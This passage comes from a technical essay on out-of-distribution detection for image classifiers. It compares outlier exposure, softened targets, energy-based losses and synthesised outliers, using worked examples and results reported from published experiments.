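Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the target could match the label frequencies when some labels are much more common than others, although equal probabilities worked well enough on their datasets. In Shah's apple-leaf data, for example, the five labels make up about 31%, 29%, 20%, 12% and 8% of the images. With these frequencies as the target, a plain outlier has a maximum softmax probability of 0.31. An ordinary leaf whose five labels are equally likely has a maximum of about 0.20, so it scores below the outlier, whereas the two would tie if the target were equal probabilities.

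We can fix this by measuring the distance from the target rather than from uniform, because g_k − t(k) = q(x) [p(k | x, in) − t(k)]. This score can't distinguish outliers from ordinary inputs whose true label probabilities equal the target. Our choice of target therefore determines which ordinary inputs the detector will confuse with outliers.

In the farm example, we could train for 0.4 on cat, 0.4 on dog, and 0.1 each on horse and sheep. The amounts by which the outputs exceed this target add up to at least 0.5 for A, 0.281 for B, 0.156 for C (which looks like a dog) and at most 0.077 for D. The order therefore becomes A, B, C, D, and the AUROC rises from 0.624 to 0.899. This works because none of the four types has label probabilities like the target. A farm with many pictures that could be either a cat or a dog would need a different target.

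The background class is the extreme case of this idea. Its target puts all the probability on a label that no ordinary input has, so p(k | x, in) can never equal t(k), and we can always recover q from the output.

### Softening the labels with a learned temperature

Wan and colleagues also object that uniform targets discard similarities between outliers and the known classes. A school bus, for example, looks more like a truck than like a cat. They call this "over-softening" and argue that it makes detection worse. Their method, AOE, flattens the network's own prediction with a temperature T and uses the result as the target. This target is the softmax of f(x)/T, where f(x) is the vector of logits, and it gets flatter as T increases. The network learns T, between 1 and 10, during training and doesn't use it at test time.

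First suppose that the target t(k) may differ between inputs but doesn't depend on the network. The optimum has the same formula as before, with a separate target for each x. If the school bus never occurs among the ordinary data, q is zero and the output equals the target. A ten-label classifier trained to give the bus a probability of 0.4 for "truck" has a maximum softmax probability of 0.4, compared with 0.1 under a uniform target, so the bus is harder to detect. If the target for every outlier equals p(k | x, in), q cancels out of the formula and the outliers have no effect on the optimum.

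*AOE* derives an upper bound on the difference between the average score of ordinary inputs and that of outliers. The bound contains a penalty proportional to the variance, across outliers, of the gap between the two largest logits. Wan and colleagues interpret this penalty as the harm from flattening predictions too far. But if every outlier has a uniform output, all of these gaps are zero, so their variance is zero and the penalty disappears. Uniform outputs on outliers also produce the largest possible difference for given scores on ordinary inputs, because a maximum softmax probability can't be lower than 1/K. Any harm from uniform targets would have to come from their effect on ordinary inputs, or on outliers unlike those in training.

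In AOE the target depends on the network, so it changes as the network learns. In one version, training alternates between updating T and updating the network, and treats the target as fixed during each network update. This process can converge only where the output equals q(x) p(k | x, in) plus (1 − q(x)) times the flattened output. For an outlier with q = 0, the output must equal its own flattened version. If T is above 1 and the logits are finite, only the uniform output satisfies this. Suppose the "truck" logit for the school bus exceeds the others by 2 and T stays at 2. The first target has a gap of 1. Once the network matches it, the next target has a gap of 0.5, and the gap keeps halving towards zero.

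Wan and colleagues prove that, at a suitable temperature, softened labels shrink the gap between the two largest logits less than uniform labels do. Their proof covers a single training step, so both methods could still eventually reach the same output. The other version of AOE trains T and the network together, with two penalties on outliers. One measures how far the flattened prediction is from uniform, and the other measures how far the prediction is from its flattened version. Neither penalty can be negative, and both are zero when the output is uniform, so a uniform output is again optimal when q = 0.

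The settled output does depend on T where outliers and ordinary inputs overlap. The table gives the maximum softmax probability for the farm photographs under the alternating version with T held constant, assuming the other labels share the remaining probability equally.

| Input | T close to 1 | T = 2 | Uniform target |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (clear) | 0.95 | 0.924 | 0.886 |
| B (ordinary but ambiguous) | 0.25 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
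| C (outlier resembling a known class) | 0.90 | 0.549 | 0.453 |
| D (plain outlier) | 0.40 | 0.271 | 0.262 |

The first column is the label confidence m of an ordinary classifier, and the last is s3. Lowering the temperature moves the output from s3 towards m, so the network makes less use of the outliers. All three columns give the order A, C, D, B and an AUROC of 0.624.

So the population optimum gives no reason to expect AOE to detect outliers better, yet Wan and colleagues report that it does. They trained ResNet-18 networks, a small and common image architecture, and compared the FPR at 95% TPR with that of standard outlier exposure. These are the results for the version that trains T and the network together:

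| Ordinary data | Similar outliers | Very different outliers |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 19.8% → 17.4% | 13.1% → 10.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 30.7% → 30.1% | 54.8% → 46.1% |
| 200-class ImageNet subset | 52.6% → 50.8% | 35.2% → 33.1% |

The abstract of *AOE* gives slightly larger gains in two cases because it reports each figure from whichever version did better. For CIFAR-100, it reports gains of 0.64 percentage points from joint training and 9.11 from alternating training.

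These gains probably do not come from preserving similarities between outliers and labels, because by far the largest gain is on test images that have the least in common with the labels, such as digits and textures. The learned temperature is also hard to interpret. In the alternating version, T is supposed to bring the flattened predictions as close to uniform as possible. A higher temperature always brings them closer, so an exact solution would set T to its limit of 10. Wan and colleagues report that the learned temperature instead converged to between 1.5 and 2 from every starting value and then declined, and that the starting value significantly affected detection.

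They also tried giving outliers random labels. If the labels are uniformly random, this has the same expected loss as outlier exposure, so it should perform about as well, and it did. On CIFAR-100 the FPR was 31.0% for similar outliers and 51.2% for very different ones. With the temperature fixed at 4.5, the FPR on very different outliers averaged 46.3%, almost the same as with the learned temperature, but it varied much more between runs (a standard deviation of 9.6 points compared with 2.3). Learning the temperature may therefore mainly make training more reliable.

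The architecture matters more than the target. When Wan and colleagues replaced ResNet-18 with a WideResNet, standard outlier exposure had an FPR of 36.3% on the very different outliers, compared with 46.1% for AOE on ResNet-18. Using AOE with the WideResNet lowered the FPR only to 35.0%. AOE's large improvement on CIFAR-100 therefore seems to come from correcting poor training or generalisation in one network. An analysis of the population optimum can neither predict nor rule out such an effect.

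## Energy-based losses

A softmax classifier has one spare number in its output, because adding a constant c to all K logits at x leaves the label probabilities unchanged. It does change the energy, E(x) = −log Σ_k exp f_k(x), which falls by c. We can write each logit as

f_k(x) = log g_k(x) − E(x)

so the logits contain the label probabilities plus one more number, and an unrestricted network can choose the two independently. Outlier exposure makes no use of this number, which is why it can't tell the common side of a euro coin from a poker chip. Logits of 22 for all 20 countries and logits of 4 for all 20 countries both give every country a probability of 1/20, but the energies are about −25 and −7.

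### Negative energy as a log density

Liu and colleagues use negative energy, −E(x), as the score. They first applied it to ordinary classifiers trained without outliers, and justified it by claiming that energy is "theoretically aligned with the probability density of the inputs". The idea builds on Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, who define a joint density from the logits:

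p(x, y) = exp f_y(x) / Z

The normalising constant Z makes the total over all inputs and labels equal one. Summing over labels gives

log p(x) = −E(x) − log Z

Since Z is the same for every x, negative energy ranks inputs exactly as the model's density does. But that density need not resemble p_in, because cross-entropy depends only on the label probabilities, and both Z and E(x) cancel out of those. Adding any function c(x) to all the logits leaves the loss unchanged but can completely change the density.

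*VOS* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) argues that energy gives log p(x) up to "some unknown factor", because p(y | x) equals p(x, y) / p(x) and the softmax is also a ratio. But the unknown factor can differ from one input to the next, since equal fractions can have different denominators. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 photograph has a negative energy of 11.19 and an image of a house number has 7.11. If these were log densities, the photograph would be about 59 times as probable as the house number. Adding 4.08 to every logit for the house number would make the energies equal without changing the classifier's predictions or loss.

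Liu and colleagues also argue that ordinary training pushes down the energy of the training data. This is partly right. If we treat the logits as free numbers and take a small gradient step of size η on an example with label y, the energy changes by about

η (Σ_k g_k² − g_y)

Suppose the network gives a picture a probability of 0.7 for "dog" and 0.1 for each of three other animals. If the label is "dog", the energy falls by 0.18η, and if it is anything else, the energy rises by 0.42η. The average change is zero when 70% of such pictures are dogs, and more generally whenever the label probabilities are correct.

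*Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) derives a score that does follow the log-likelihood, under the assumption that a network's internal features are normally distributed within each class. A small example with the same assumption shows what an ordinary classifier's energy can miss. Let there be one feature z, with variance 1 and a mean of 2 for one label and −2 for the other, and let the labels be equally common. Logits of 2z − 2 and −2z − 2 give exactly the right label probabilities, and the true log density is

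log p_in(z) = −E(z) − z²/2 + constant

The z² term is the same for both labels, so it cancels in the softmax, and including it would not change the classifier's predictions. Without it, negative energy rises from 2 at z = 2 to 18 at z = 10, although the density is lower at z = 10 by a factor of e³².

Training has to control Z to make the energy a real log density. Grathwohl and colleagues add a second term to the loss that lowers the energy of real images and raises it on images sampled from the model. They produce the samples by starting from noise and taking many small, noisy steps towards lower energy. When a model trained this way on CIFAR-10 was tested on telling CIFAR-10 images from images of house numbers, its likelihood had an AUROC of 0.67 and its maximum softmax probability had 0.89. Even a perfect density would be the best score only for some outliers, such as uniformly distributed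 ones.

The energy of an ordinary classifier often beats the softmax score in practice. The population optimum can't explain this, so the reason must be the architecture and how training reaches its solution.

### The squared-hinge loss

With training outliers, we can choose the energy deliberately. Liu and colleagues fine-tune a classifier with two margins, m_in and m_out, where m_in is the lower one. The loss is

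- −log g_y(x) + β max(0, E(x) − m_in)² for an ordinary input with label y;
- β max(0, m_out − E(x))² for an outlier.

The loss penalizes an ordinary input only if its energy is above m_in, and an outlier only if its energy is below m_out. The weight β, which Liu and colleagues set to 0.1, multiplies both penalties, so unlike λ in earlier losses, it doesn't change the balance between ordinary inputs and outliers.

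Bitterwolf and colleagues derive the optimum by splitting the problem in two. The cross-entropy depends only on the label probabilities and the penalties depend only on the energy, so we can minimise them separately. The label probabilities are then those of an ordinary classifier, p(k | x, in). With equal shares of ordinary inputs and outliers, the energy minimises

q(x) max(0, E − m_in)² + (1 − q(x)) max(0, m_out − E)²

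If q is strictly between 0 and 1, the best energy lies between the margins. Below m_in, raising the energy reduces the outlier penalty at no cost, and above m_out, lowering it reduces the other penalty at no cost. Between the margins the derivative is 2q(E − m_in) − 2(1 − q)(m_out − E), which is zero at E = q m_in + (1 − q) m_out. Therefore

−E(x) = q(x) (m_out − m_in) − m_out

This is a rising straight line in q, so negative energy is ranking equivalent to the discriminator score s1. For illustration, margins of −25 and −7 give −E = 7 + 18q:

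| Input | q | m | Negative energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (clear) | 0.909 | 0.95 | 23.4 |
| B (ordinary but ambiguous) | 0.938 | 0.25 | 23.9 |
| C (outlier resembling a known class) | 0.313 | 0.90 | 12.6 |
| D (plain outlier) | 0.077 | 0.40 | 8.4 |

The order is B, A, C, D, with the maximum AUROC of 0.904. Outlier exposure ranked B last with the same K outputs and the same data.

Any two margins give this ranking as long as m_in is below m_out. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues report that the best m_in was −23 for CIFAR-10 and −27 for CIFAR-100, with m_out at −5 for both. Their main text swaps the two search ranges. If m_in were −5 and m_out were −23, any energy between those values would have zero penalty for both ordinary inputs and outliers, so the loss would not train the model to separate them.

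### Inputs that occur in only one dataset

The derivation assumed that q is strictly between 0 and 1. Where q = 1, only the ordinary penalty applies, so every energy at or below m_in is equally good. Likewise, every energy at or above m_out is equally good where q = 0. Bitterwolf and colleagues note this in parentheses, but their corollary that the method is equivalent to a binary discriminator needs the assumption. For example, all euro coins have q = 1, so a discriminator gives them the same score, while their negative energies could be 25, 30 or 40 in any order.

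This is harmless if the test outliers follow the training distribution, because none of them occur among the inputs with q = 1. It matters if the outliers change, for example if the detector later meets counterfeits that look exactly like one country's coins. A discriminator that gives every coin the same score has an AUROC of 0.5 against them. With energy, the AUROC could be well above or below 0.5, depending on how the energies of that country's coins compare with those of other coins.

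Inputs with q close to 1 are also hard to order in practice. With the margins above, q = 0.99 and q = 0.9999 give negative energies of 24.82 and 25.00, so a small error can reverse their order. The corresponding values of log r are 4.6 and 9.2.

### Logistic losses on the energy

Du and colleagues replace the squared hinge with a logistic loss, which needs no margins. They pass the energy through a small learned network. If we write the result as v(x) = ψ(−E(x)), the loss is

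- log(1 + exp(−v(x))) for an ordinary input;
- log(1 + exp(v(x))) for an outlier.

This is the loss of a logistic discriminator with logit v, so with equal weights the optimum is

ψ(−E(x)) = log r(x)

If ψ is strictly increasing, negative energy ranks inputs in the same order as r. For instance, if ψ only subtracts 16, the negative energies of A, B, C and D are 18.3, 18.7, 15.2 and 13.5.

However, Du and colleagues don't require ψ to be increasing. With a decreasing ψ, the network could reach the same v by giving ordinary inputs high energies and outliers low ones. This wouldn't affect their own detector, which thresholds the logistic output. But *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (Karzanov and Detyniecki, 2026) uses plain energy as the score at test time, including for networks trained with the logistic loss. For those networks, the population optimum justifies using plain energy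 only if ψ turned out to be increasing.

Karzanov and Detyniecki's default loss instead compares an ordinary input x with an outlier x′. With energy as the quantity compared, it is

max(0, E(x) − E(x′) + margin)

Liu and colleagues tried a loss of this form and found that the energies never settled, which makes sense because adding the same constant to all energies leaves the loss unchanged. The loss's optimum also doesn't always rank inputs by r. With a fixed margin, the optimum orders the farm photographs correctly as B, A, C, D. But if we move half a percentage point of outlier probability from D to B, which lowers r(B) from 15 to 12, the optimum gives A and B the same energy even though r(A) is still 10.

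### Outliers synthesised from features

Real outlier datasets can be costly or infeasible to collect, as Du (2025) notes in *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning*. Virtual outlier synthesis (VOS) instead makes outliers from the ordinary data. It fits a normal distribution to each class's features at the input to the network's last layer, using one covariance matrix for all classes. It then draws 10,000 points per class, keeps the least likely one as an outlier, and applies the last layer to get its logits.

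The optimum is the same as before, with the generator's distribution as p_out. For a single class whose features really are normal, we can calculate the density ratio. Let S(z) be the probability that a random draw is more likely than z. The generator keeps z only if the other 9,999 draws are all more likely, so p_out(z) = 10,000 · p_in(z) · S(z)^9999 and

r(z) = 1 / [10,000 · S(z)^9999]

This falls steadily as z moves away from the class mean. The ideal detector therefore ranks features by their density under the fitted normal distribution, which we could compute without any outliers. The outliers do supply a threshold, r = 1, which occurs at about S = 0.9991 and flags the least likely 0.09% of ordinary inputs.

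A network that computes energy from fixed features can't reach this optimum with an increasing ψ. The logits are linear in the features, so negative energy is a convex function of the features. The synthesised outliers lie in the same directions from the class mean as ordinary features, but farther out. With 128 features, they are about 14 standard deviations from the mean, compared with about 11 for a typical ordinary input. The average of a convex function over all directions never falls as the distance grows, so the outliers' average negative energy is at least as high as that of ordinary inputs, when it should be lower. In the example with one feature, an outlier for the class centred at 2 is equally likely to lie near −2 or near 6. Its negative energy is about 2 in the first case and 10 in the second, for an average of 6, compared with 2 at the class mean.

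VOS nevertheless works in practice. Perhaps ψ is not increasing, the features are not normal, or training rearranges the features helpfully. Du and colleagues' experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

The VOS experiments show how much the choice of outliers matters. An object detector was trained on 20 kinds of everyday object and tested on images containing none of them. VOS had an AUROC of 88.7%. With the same logistic loss but Gaussian noise as the outliers, the AUROC was 86.0%, and with noise added to ordinary features, it was 68.0%. Using image regions that the detector had proposed but that contained no known object as outliers gave between 63.5% and 77.3%, depending on how the regions were chosen. Changing the loss while keeping the VOS outliers made less difference, with 87.9% for the squared hinge and 85.3% for an extra outlier class.

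Karzanov and Detyniecki object that real features and real outliers may be far from normally distributed. Their generator finds the directions in which the features vary least and moves away from a class mean along one of them, or along their average. It stops at a distance, measured in standard deviations, between the 95th and 99th percentiles for held-out ordinary data. They intend the outliers to be neither trivial to detect nor impossible to separate from ordinary data.

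Whether such an outlier is hard to detect depends on whether the network uses total distance from the mean or distance in individual directions. With 128 normally distributed features, the outlier lies about 12.5 to 13 standard deviations from the mean, which is unremarkable as a total distance. But all of that distance is in a single direction, where ordinary inputs rarely go beyond 3 or 4 standard deviations.

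At any stage of training, these outliers occupy only a few line segments in feature space. The density ratio is zero on those segments and infinite everywhere else that ordinary inputs occur, so an ideal detector could reject the segments and accept everything else. Any ability to detect other outliers must come from how the network extends the energy beyond the segments, which the population optimum doesn't determine.

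## Which outliers each score is optimal for, and when the scores agree

Training with outliers leads to one of three scores, depending on the loss. A logistic discriminator and the energy loss estimate s1 or a score that ranks inputs the same way, a background class provides s1 or s2, and outlier exposure provides s3. If the test outliers come from the same distribution as the training outliers, s1 is the best of the three. If they don't, another score may be better, and we can work out which outliers it is better for.

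### From a score to its outliers

The Neyman–Pearson lemma goes from outliers to a score: given the outliers, the density ratio is best. To go the other way, take any positive score s and construct test outliers whose density ratio ranks inputs as s does. The simplest choice is

p_test(x) = p_in(x) / [Z · s(x)], with Z = Σ_x p_in(x) / s(x)

The constant Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The density ratio p_in(x) / p_test(x) is then Z · s(x), a constant multiple of s, so no score has a higher ROC curve than s against these outliers. The construction works whenever Z, the average of 1/s over ordinary inputs, is finite. Z can be infinite only if s comes too close to zero on too many of those inputs.

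If s is p_in, then p_test is uniform, which matches the result of Järve and colleagues that density is optimal for uniform outliers. *FLatS* (2023) argues that most detectors based on distance from the training data are density estimators, so using one amounts to assuming uniform outliers.

Density is also optimal for some outliers that are not uniform. Dividing p_in by any positive, strictly increasing function of s gives another outlier distribution for which s is optimal. This also helps when Z is infinite. For example, there is no uniform distribution over the whole number line, but if p_in is normal, dividing it by √p_in gives a wider normal distribution. If a score can be negative, as negative energy can, we can exponentiate it first.

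So each score is optimal for a family of outlier distributions, some easier to detect than others. Replacing s with s² moves outliers towards low-scoring inputs, which raises the AUROC of s, but s is still the best score.

### The three scores on the farm

These are the scores for the farm photographs, with equal weight on ordinary inputs and training outliers:

| Input | r | m | s1 | s2 | s3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
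| A (clear) | 10 | 0.95 | 0.909 | 0.864 | 0.886 |
| B (ordinary but ambiguous) | 15 | 0.25 | 0.938 | 0.234 | 0.250 |
| C (outlier resembling a known class) | 0.455 | 0.90 | 0.313 | 0.281 | 0.453 |
| D (plain outlier) | 0.083 | 0.40 | 0.077 | 0.031 | 0.262 |
| Order | B, A, C, D | A, C, D, B | B, A, C, D | A, C, B, D | A, C, D, B |
| AUROC, training outliers | 0.904 | 0.624 | 0.904 | 0.803 | 0.624 |

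For s1, dividing p_in by q gives p_in + p_out, an equal mixture of ordinary inputs and training outliers. Dividing p_in by r, which ranks inputs identically, gives the training outliers alone. So s1 suits outliers like those in training, whether or not ordinary inputs are mixed in.

Label confidence m is optimal for outliers with density proportional to p_in(x) / m(x). These are ordinary inputs reweighted towards the ambiguous ones, which get up to K times the weight of inputs whose label is certain. On the farm, 59% of these outliers are type B, compared with 30% of ordinary inputs. A camera with a dirty lens might produce outliers like these.

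The product score s2 combines the two. Dividing p_in by q·m gives

[p_in(x) + p_out(x)] / m(x)

which is the pooled training data, ordinary inputs and outliers together, reweighted by 1/m. After normalisation, this puts 0.144 on A, 0.319 on B, 0.133 on C and 0.405 on D. Against these outliers s2 has an AUROC of 0.762 and s1 has 0.638, the reverse of the original result. B is the reason. It was 2% of the training outliers and is now almost a third of the test outliers, so a score that ranks it first makes many more mistakes.

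The same calculation for s3 puts more than half of the outliers on B. The family of s3 also includes a more extreme case, because subtracting 1/K from s3 preserves its ranking but makes the score of B zero. If we then add a tiny positive constant to avoid dividing by zero, practically all outliers are of type B.

Each row of the next table uses a different distribution of test outliers. Only the outliers change, so each score orders the four types as it did above. Outlier exposure and plain label confidence share a column because they order the types the same way.

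| Test outliers | Share of A, B, C, D | s1 | s2 | s3 or m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 0.05, 0.02, 0.33, 0.60 | 0.904 | 0.803 | 0.624 |
| p_in / s2 | 0.144, 0.319, 0.133, 0.405 | 0.638 | 0.762 | 0.656 |
| p_in / s3 | 0.247, 0.525, 0.145, 0.084 | 0.423 | 0.646 | 0.648 |
| p_in / m | 0.261, 0.595, 0.083, 0.062 | 0.365 | 0.649 | 0.660 |
| Type B only | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.150 | 0.800 | 0.850 |

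The product score is never the worst here. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend it as the safest option when the outliers are unknown, and the farm example at least illustrates why a compromise might be useful. They leave open whether s2 is ever fundamentally inferior to s3. In the last row, s2 is worse than s3, but only by 0.05. With the euro coins and poker chips, s3 had an AUROC of 0.75, while s2 had 1.

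I'm cautious about treating the lower rows as realistic, though, because m doesn't measure how strange an input is. A wolf that looks exactly like a dog has a high m, so weighting by 1/m makes such wolves rarer among the outliers, even though they are the kind of outlier a farm might worry about. Ambiguous labels and unfamiliar inputs may go together in some applications, but the definitions don't require it.

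### When the rankings coincide

Suppose m has the same value, c, at every input. Then

s1 = q, s2 = c·q, s3 = 1/K + (c − 1/K)·q

If c is above 1/K, all three scores increase strictly with q, so they are ranking equivalent. If c equals 1/K, s1 and s2 still agree, but s3 is 1/K everywhere and its AUROC is 0.5. This would happen if every photograph of a euro coin showed the common side.

A dataset is close to the first case when people rarely disagree about its labels. One way to check is to have many people label the same images. Paplhám and colleagues use CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and treat the share of labels each class receives as a reference for its true probability. The largest share for an image is then a rough estimate of m. With fifty labels and a true m of 0.95, its standard error is about 0.03. Disagreement between people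 may also differ from the ambiguity in the labels the classifier was trained on.

When m does vary, we can find exactly which pairs of inputs the scores order differently. Let x have the higher posterior, so that s1 prefers it: q(x) > q(x'). The product score prefers x' if q(x')·m(x') > q(x)·m(x), or

m(x') / m(x) > q(x) / q(x')

The advantage of x' in label confidence has to exceed the advantage of x in the posterior, both measured as ratios. For s3, the condition is the same after subtracting 1/K from each m:

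[m(x') − 1/K] / [m(x) − 1/K] > q(x) / q(x')

If x is B and x' is C, B's posterior is 3 times C's, but C's label confidence is 3.6 times B's, so s2 ranks C higher. B's posterior is about 12 times D's, and D's label confidence is only 1.6 times B's, so s2 ranks B above D. With s3, the denominator for B is zero, so B ranks below every input that has a positive q and a label confidence above 1/K.

Subtracting the same positive amount from two numbers increases the ratio of the larger to the smaller. So s3 reverses every pair that s2 reverses, and usually some others. This is a precise version of Bitterwolf and colleagues' remark that s3 emphasizes the classifier more than s2 does.

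If m always lies between 0.9 and 1, s2 can reverse the order of two inputs only if their posteriors are within a factor of 1.11 of each other. With ten labels, the limit for s3 is 1.125. So an input with q = 0.5 can't rank above one with q = 0.6 under any of the scores.

This agreement is weaker for inputs that look very ordinary, where all posteriors are close to 1. Suppose one input has q = 0.999 and m = 0.95, and another has q = 0.96 and m = 1. Their density ratios are 999 and 24, which justifies ranking the first one higher, as s1 does. But s2 ranks the second one higher, because it is 0.949 for the first and 0.960 for the second. Among such inputs, s2 and s3 depend mostly on m, even if m hardly varies. This matters little when test outliers resemble the training outliers, since few of those have q near 1, but it can matter a great deal for outliers that the discriminator misclassifies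 as ordinary inputs.

### How far apart s2 and s3 can be

From their definitions,

s3(x) − s2(x) = (1 − q(x)) / K

The gap between s2 and s3 is at most 1/K, which is 0.001 with 1,000 labels. If two inputs' s2 scores differ by more than 1/K, s3 ranks them in the same order, because the term (1 − q)/K can't differ between them by more than 1/K.

But a small gap between the scores doesn't guarantee similar detection, because AUROC depends only on the order in which a score ranks the inputs. With 1,000 countries, s2 would be 0.001 for the common side of a coin and 0 for a poker chip, while s3 would be 0.001 for both. The AUROC would still be 1 for s2 and 0.75 for s3. More labels do bring the two rankings closer on inputs whose most likely label has a substantial probability, since subtracting 0.001 from an m of 0.5 makes little difference.

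### How the outlier weight changes the rankings

So far λ, the weight on outliers in the loss, has been 1. Changing it never reorders s1, because q = r / (r + λ) increases with r at any positive weight, but it can reorder s2. To find where that happens, write the product score as

s2(x) = r(x) m(x) / [r(x) + λ]

Setting s2(x) equal to s2(x') and solving for λ gives the weight at which the two inputs tie:

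λ = r(x) r(x') [m(x') − m(x)] / [r(x) m(x) − r(x') m(x')]

The equation is linear in λ, so two inputs change order at most once as λ grows, and never if the solution is negative. For B and C, the numerator is 15 × 0.455 × 0.65, about 4.43, and the denominator is 3.75 − 0.41, about 3.34, so they tie at λ ≈ 1.33. B and D tie at λ ≈ 0.05. A ranks first at every λ.

| Outlier weight | Order under s2 | AUROC, training outliers |
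|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | A, C, D, B | 0.624 |
| 0.05 to 1.33 | A, C, B, D | 0.803 |
| Above 1.33 | A, B, C, D | 0.899 |

s2 ranks by m when the weight is very small and by r·m when it is very large. It never gives the same order as s1, because B's r is only slightly higher than A's, while its m is much lower.

The formula for s3 is the same, except that 1/K is subtracted from each m. The discussion of outlier exposure compared two inputs, one with r = 10 and m = 0.5 and the other with r = 1 and m = 0.95. With K = 4 labels, their ranking swaps at λ = 2.5 under s3 and at λ = 1.11 under s2, so the outlier weight λ must be larger under s3 before the density ratio outweighs the label confidence.

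The outlier model of s2 explains what the choice of λ means. With a general weight, p_in / s2 is proportional to

[p_in(x) + λ p_out(x)] / m(x)

so λ sets how much the expected test outliers resemble the training outliers and how much they resemble ordinary data. A small λ suits ambiguous ordinary-looking inputs, and a large λ suits the more ambiguous of the training outliers. People usually choose λ to make training work well, but if they use s2 or s3 they are also choosing which test outliers to favour.

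With a background class or a separate discriminator, we can make this choice after training. The odds q / (1 − q) equal r / λ, so multiplying them by the training weight λ gives r, from which we can compute s2 for any other weight. For B, a network trained with λ = 1 has odds of 15. At λ = 2, its posterior would be 15/17 and s2 would be 0.221, above the 0.167 for C. We can't do this with outlier exposure, because its K label probabilities don't generally determine q.

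### Inputs that never occur in the ordinary data

The label probabilities come from dividing the probability of an input together with a label by the probability of the input:

p(y | x, in) = p(x, y | in) / p_in(x)

If p_in(x) is zero, the numerator is also zero for every label, so the fraction is 0/0. For example, ordinary data cannot determine which animal a photograph of a circuit board would show if it were a farm photograph. So m(x) is undefined for such x, and strictly, so are the formulas for s2 and s3.

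If the circuit board does occur among the training outliers, the gap doesn't affect the optimal scores. The board's posterior is zero, so s2 is 0 and s3 is 1/K for any m between 1/K and 1. Minimising the losses directly gives the same values without using m.

s2 also remains optimal if we add any share of such outliers to a distribution for which it is optimal. These outliers score 0, every ordinary input scores above 0, and the density ratios of all other inputs change by the same factor. The same is true for s3, provided that no ordinary input has an m of exactly 1/K. The scores therefore disagree only about outliers that could also be ordinary inputs.

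A trained network only approximates the optimum, so the undefined quantity can affect the score. In the joint design, the classifier's loss covers only ordinary inputs, so the classifier is not trained to assign label probabilities to circuit boards. If the discriminator outputs 0.05 instead of 0 for the circuit board and there are ten labels, s2 can be anywhere from 0.005 to 0.05, depending on how the classifier extrapolates.

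The effect is larger for inputs absent from both datasets. For these inputs, q is also zero divided by zero, so all three scores depend on extrapolation. If the discriminator gives such an input 0.9 and there are ten labels, s2 lies between 0.09 and 0.9. s2 can flag an outlier that s1 accepts if the classifier happens to be unsure, but the label information doesn't help when the classifier is confident.

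Training outliers that cover the whole input space formally define q everywhere, but training can still leave the network unconstrained on some inputs. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a discriminator to separate CIFAR-10 from uniform noise, which covers every possible image, and compared it with the likelihood of a PixelCNN++ model. The two scores are ranking equivalent at the optimum, and both separated CIFAR-10 from noise perfectly. With house numbers as the outliers, however, the discriminator had an AUROC of 71.2% and the likelihood had 7.1%. With photographs of classrooms, the discriminator had 34.7% and the likelihood had 89.0%. Neither training method constrained its network on photographs like these, and Bitterwolf and colleagues attribute the differences to random fluctuation.

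## Do networks trained with these losses behave alike?

When the training outliers are photographs and the ordinary data have labels, networks trained with different losses perform, at least on average, much more alike than that discriminator and that likelihood model do.

The main evidence is a controlled comparison that Bitterwolf and colleagues published in 2022. They trained the same architecture, a 40-layer Wide Residual Network, with each loss for 100 passes through the data, using the same image augmentation and an outlier weight λ of 1. The ordinary data were CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The training outliers were photographs from OpenImages, a collection of nearly nine million, shrunk to CIFAR's 32 × 32 pixels. The test outliers came from other sources: house numbers, classrooms, two kinds of noise, the other CIFAR dataset and the web collection 80 Million Tiny Images. They also used celebrity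 faces for CIFAR-10, but not for CIFAR-100, because its labels include "man" and "woman".

Training was matched across the methods except for the energy loss, which was used to fine-tune the finished plain classifier for 10 passes. Its results therefore reflect both the loss and the different schedule.

They summarised most of the methods with an average over five settings. Two are those above, and two more use 80 Million Tiny Images as the training outliers instead of OpenImages. The fifth is Restricted ImageNet, which has nine groups of animals as labels and the remaining ImageNet categories as outliers. FPR is again the share of outliers accepted. "Joint network" here means a classifier and a discriminator that share layers.

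| Method | Mean FPR at 95% TPR |
|---|---|
| Plain classifier | 60.8% |
| Outlier exposure (s3) | 19.5% |
| Background class, s1 | 19.3% |
| Background class, s2 or s3 | 19.6% |
| Joint network, s1 | 18.9% |
| Joint network, s2 or s3 | 18.4% |

Training with outliers removes about two thirds of the plain classifier's errors, and the choice of method changes the average by about one percentage point. The table omits the energy loss, which averages 24.1% over the four CIFAR settings, compared with 23.3% for outlier exposure.

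### New images from the training source

Experiments can show whether trained networks come close to the population optimum in the theorem. The most direct test uses new images from the same source as the training outliers, because the optimum applies only to that distribution. At detecting these images, s1 should do best, and outlier exposure should do as well as s3 computed from a background-class network.

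Bitterwolf and colleagues ran this test on held-out OpenImages photographs but left it out of their averages. These are the shares of outliers accepted with CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data, with the standard deviation over five training runs:

| Training | s1 | s2 | s3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background class | 0.05 ± 0.01% | 1.09 ± 0.34% | 1.16 ± 0.35% |
| Joint network | 0.05 ± 0.02% | 0.95 ± 0.23% | 1.03 ± 0.24% |
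| Outlier exposure | – | – | 2.75 ± 0.49% |

The discriminator score is clearly the best, as the theory predicts. Outlier exposure has the same optimum as s3 from the other two designs, but it does worse by more than the variation between runs. The energy loss should match s1, but it accepted 1.4% in its single run. So these networks are close to the optimum but have not reached it.

In the other settings, too, s1 usually beats s2 on outliers from the training source. The exception is Restricted ImageNet, where, with a background class, s1 accepts 6.5% of them and s2 accepts 6.0%. There, s2 also beats s1 with the joint network. With perfect estimates, s2 couldn't beat s1, but a trained network's estimate of q has errors, and multiplying by the label confidence may correct some of them.

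The scores s2 and s3 are almost indistinguishable in all these experiments. This agrees with the theory but hardly tests it, because few CIFAR-10 photographs have nearly equal label probabilities. A proper test would need images that do, such as photographs of the common side of a euro coin labelled by issuing country.

Similar error rates are weak evidence that two losses lead to the same score. Showing that they do would require comparing how the networks rank the same images, but Bitterwolf and colleagues report only error rates and AUROCs.

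### Outliers that look like ordinary photographs

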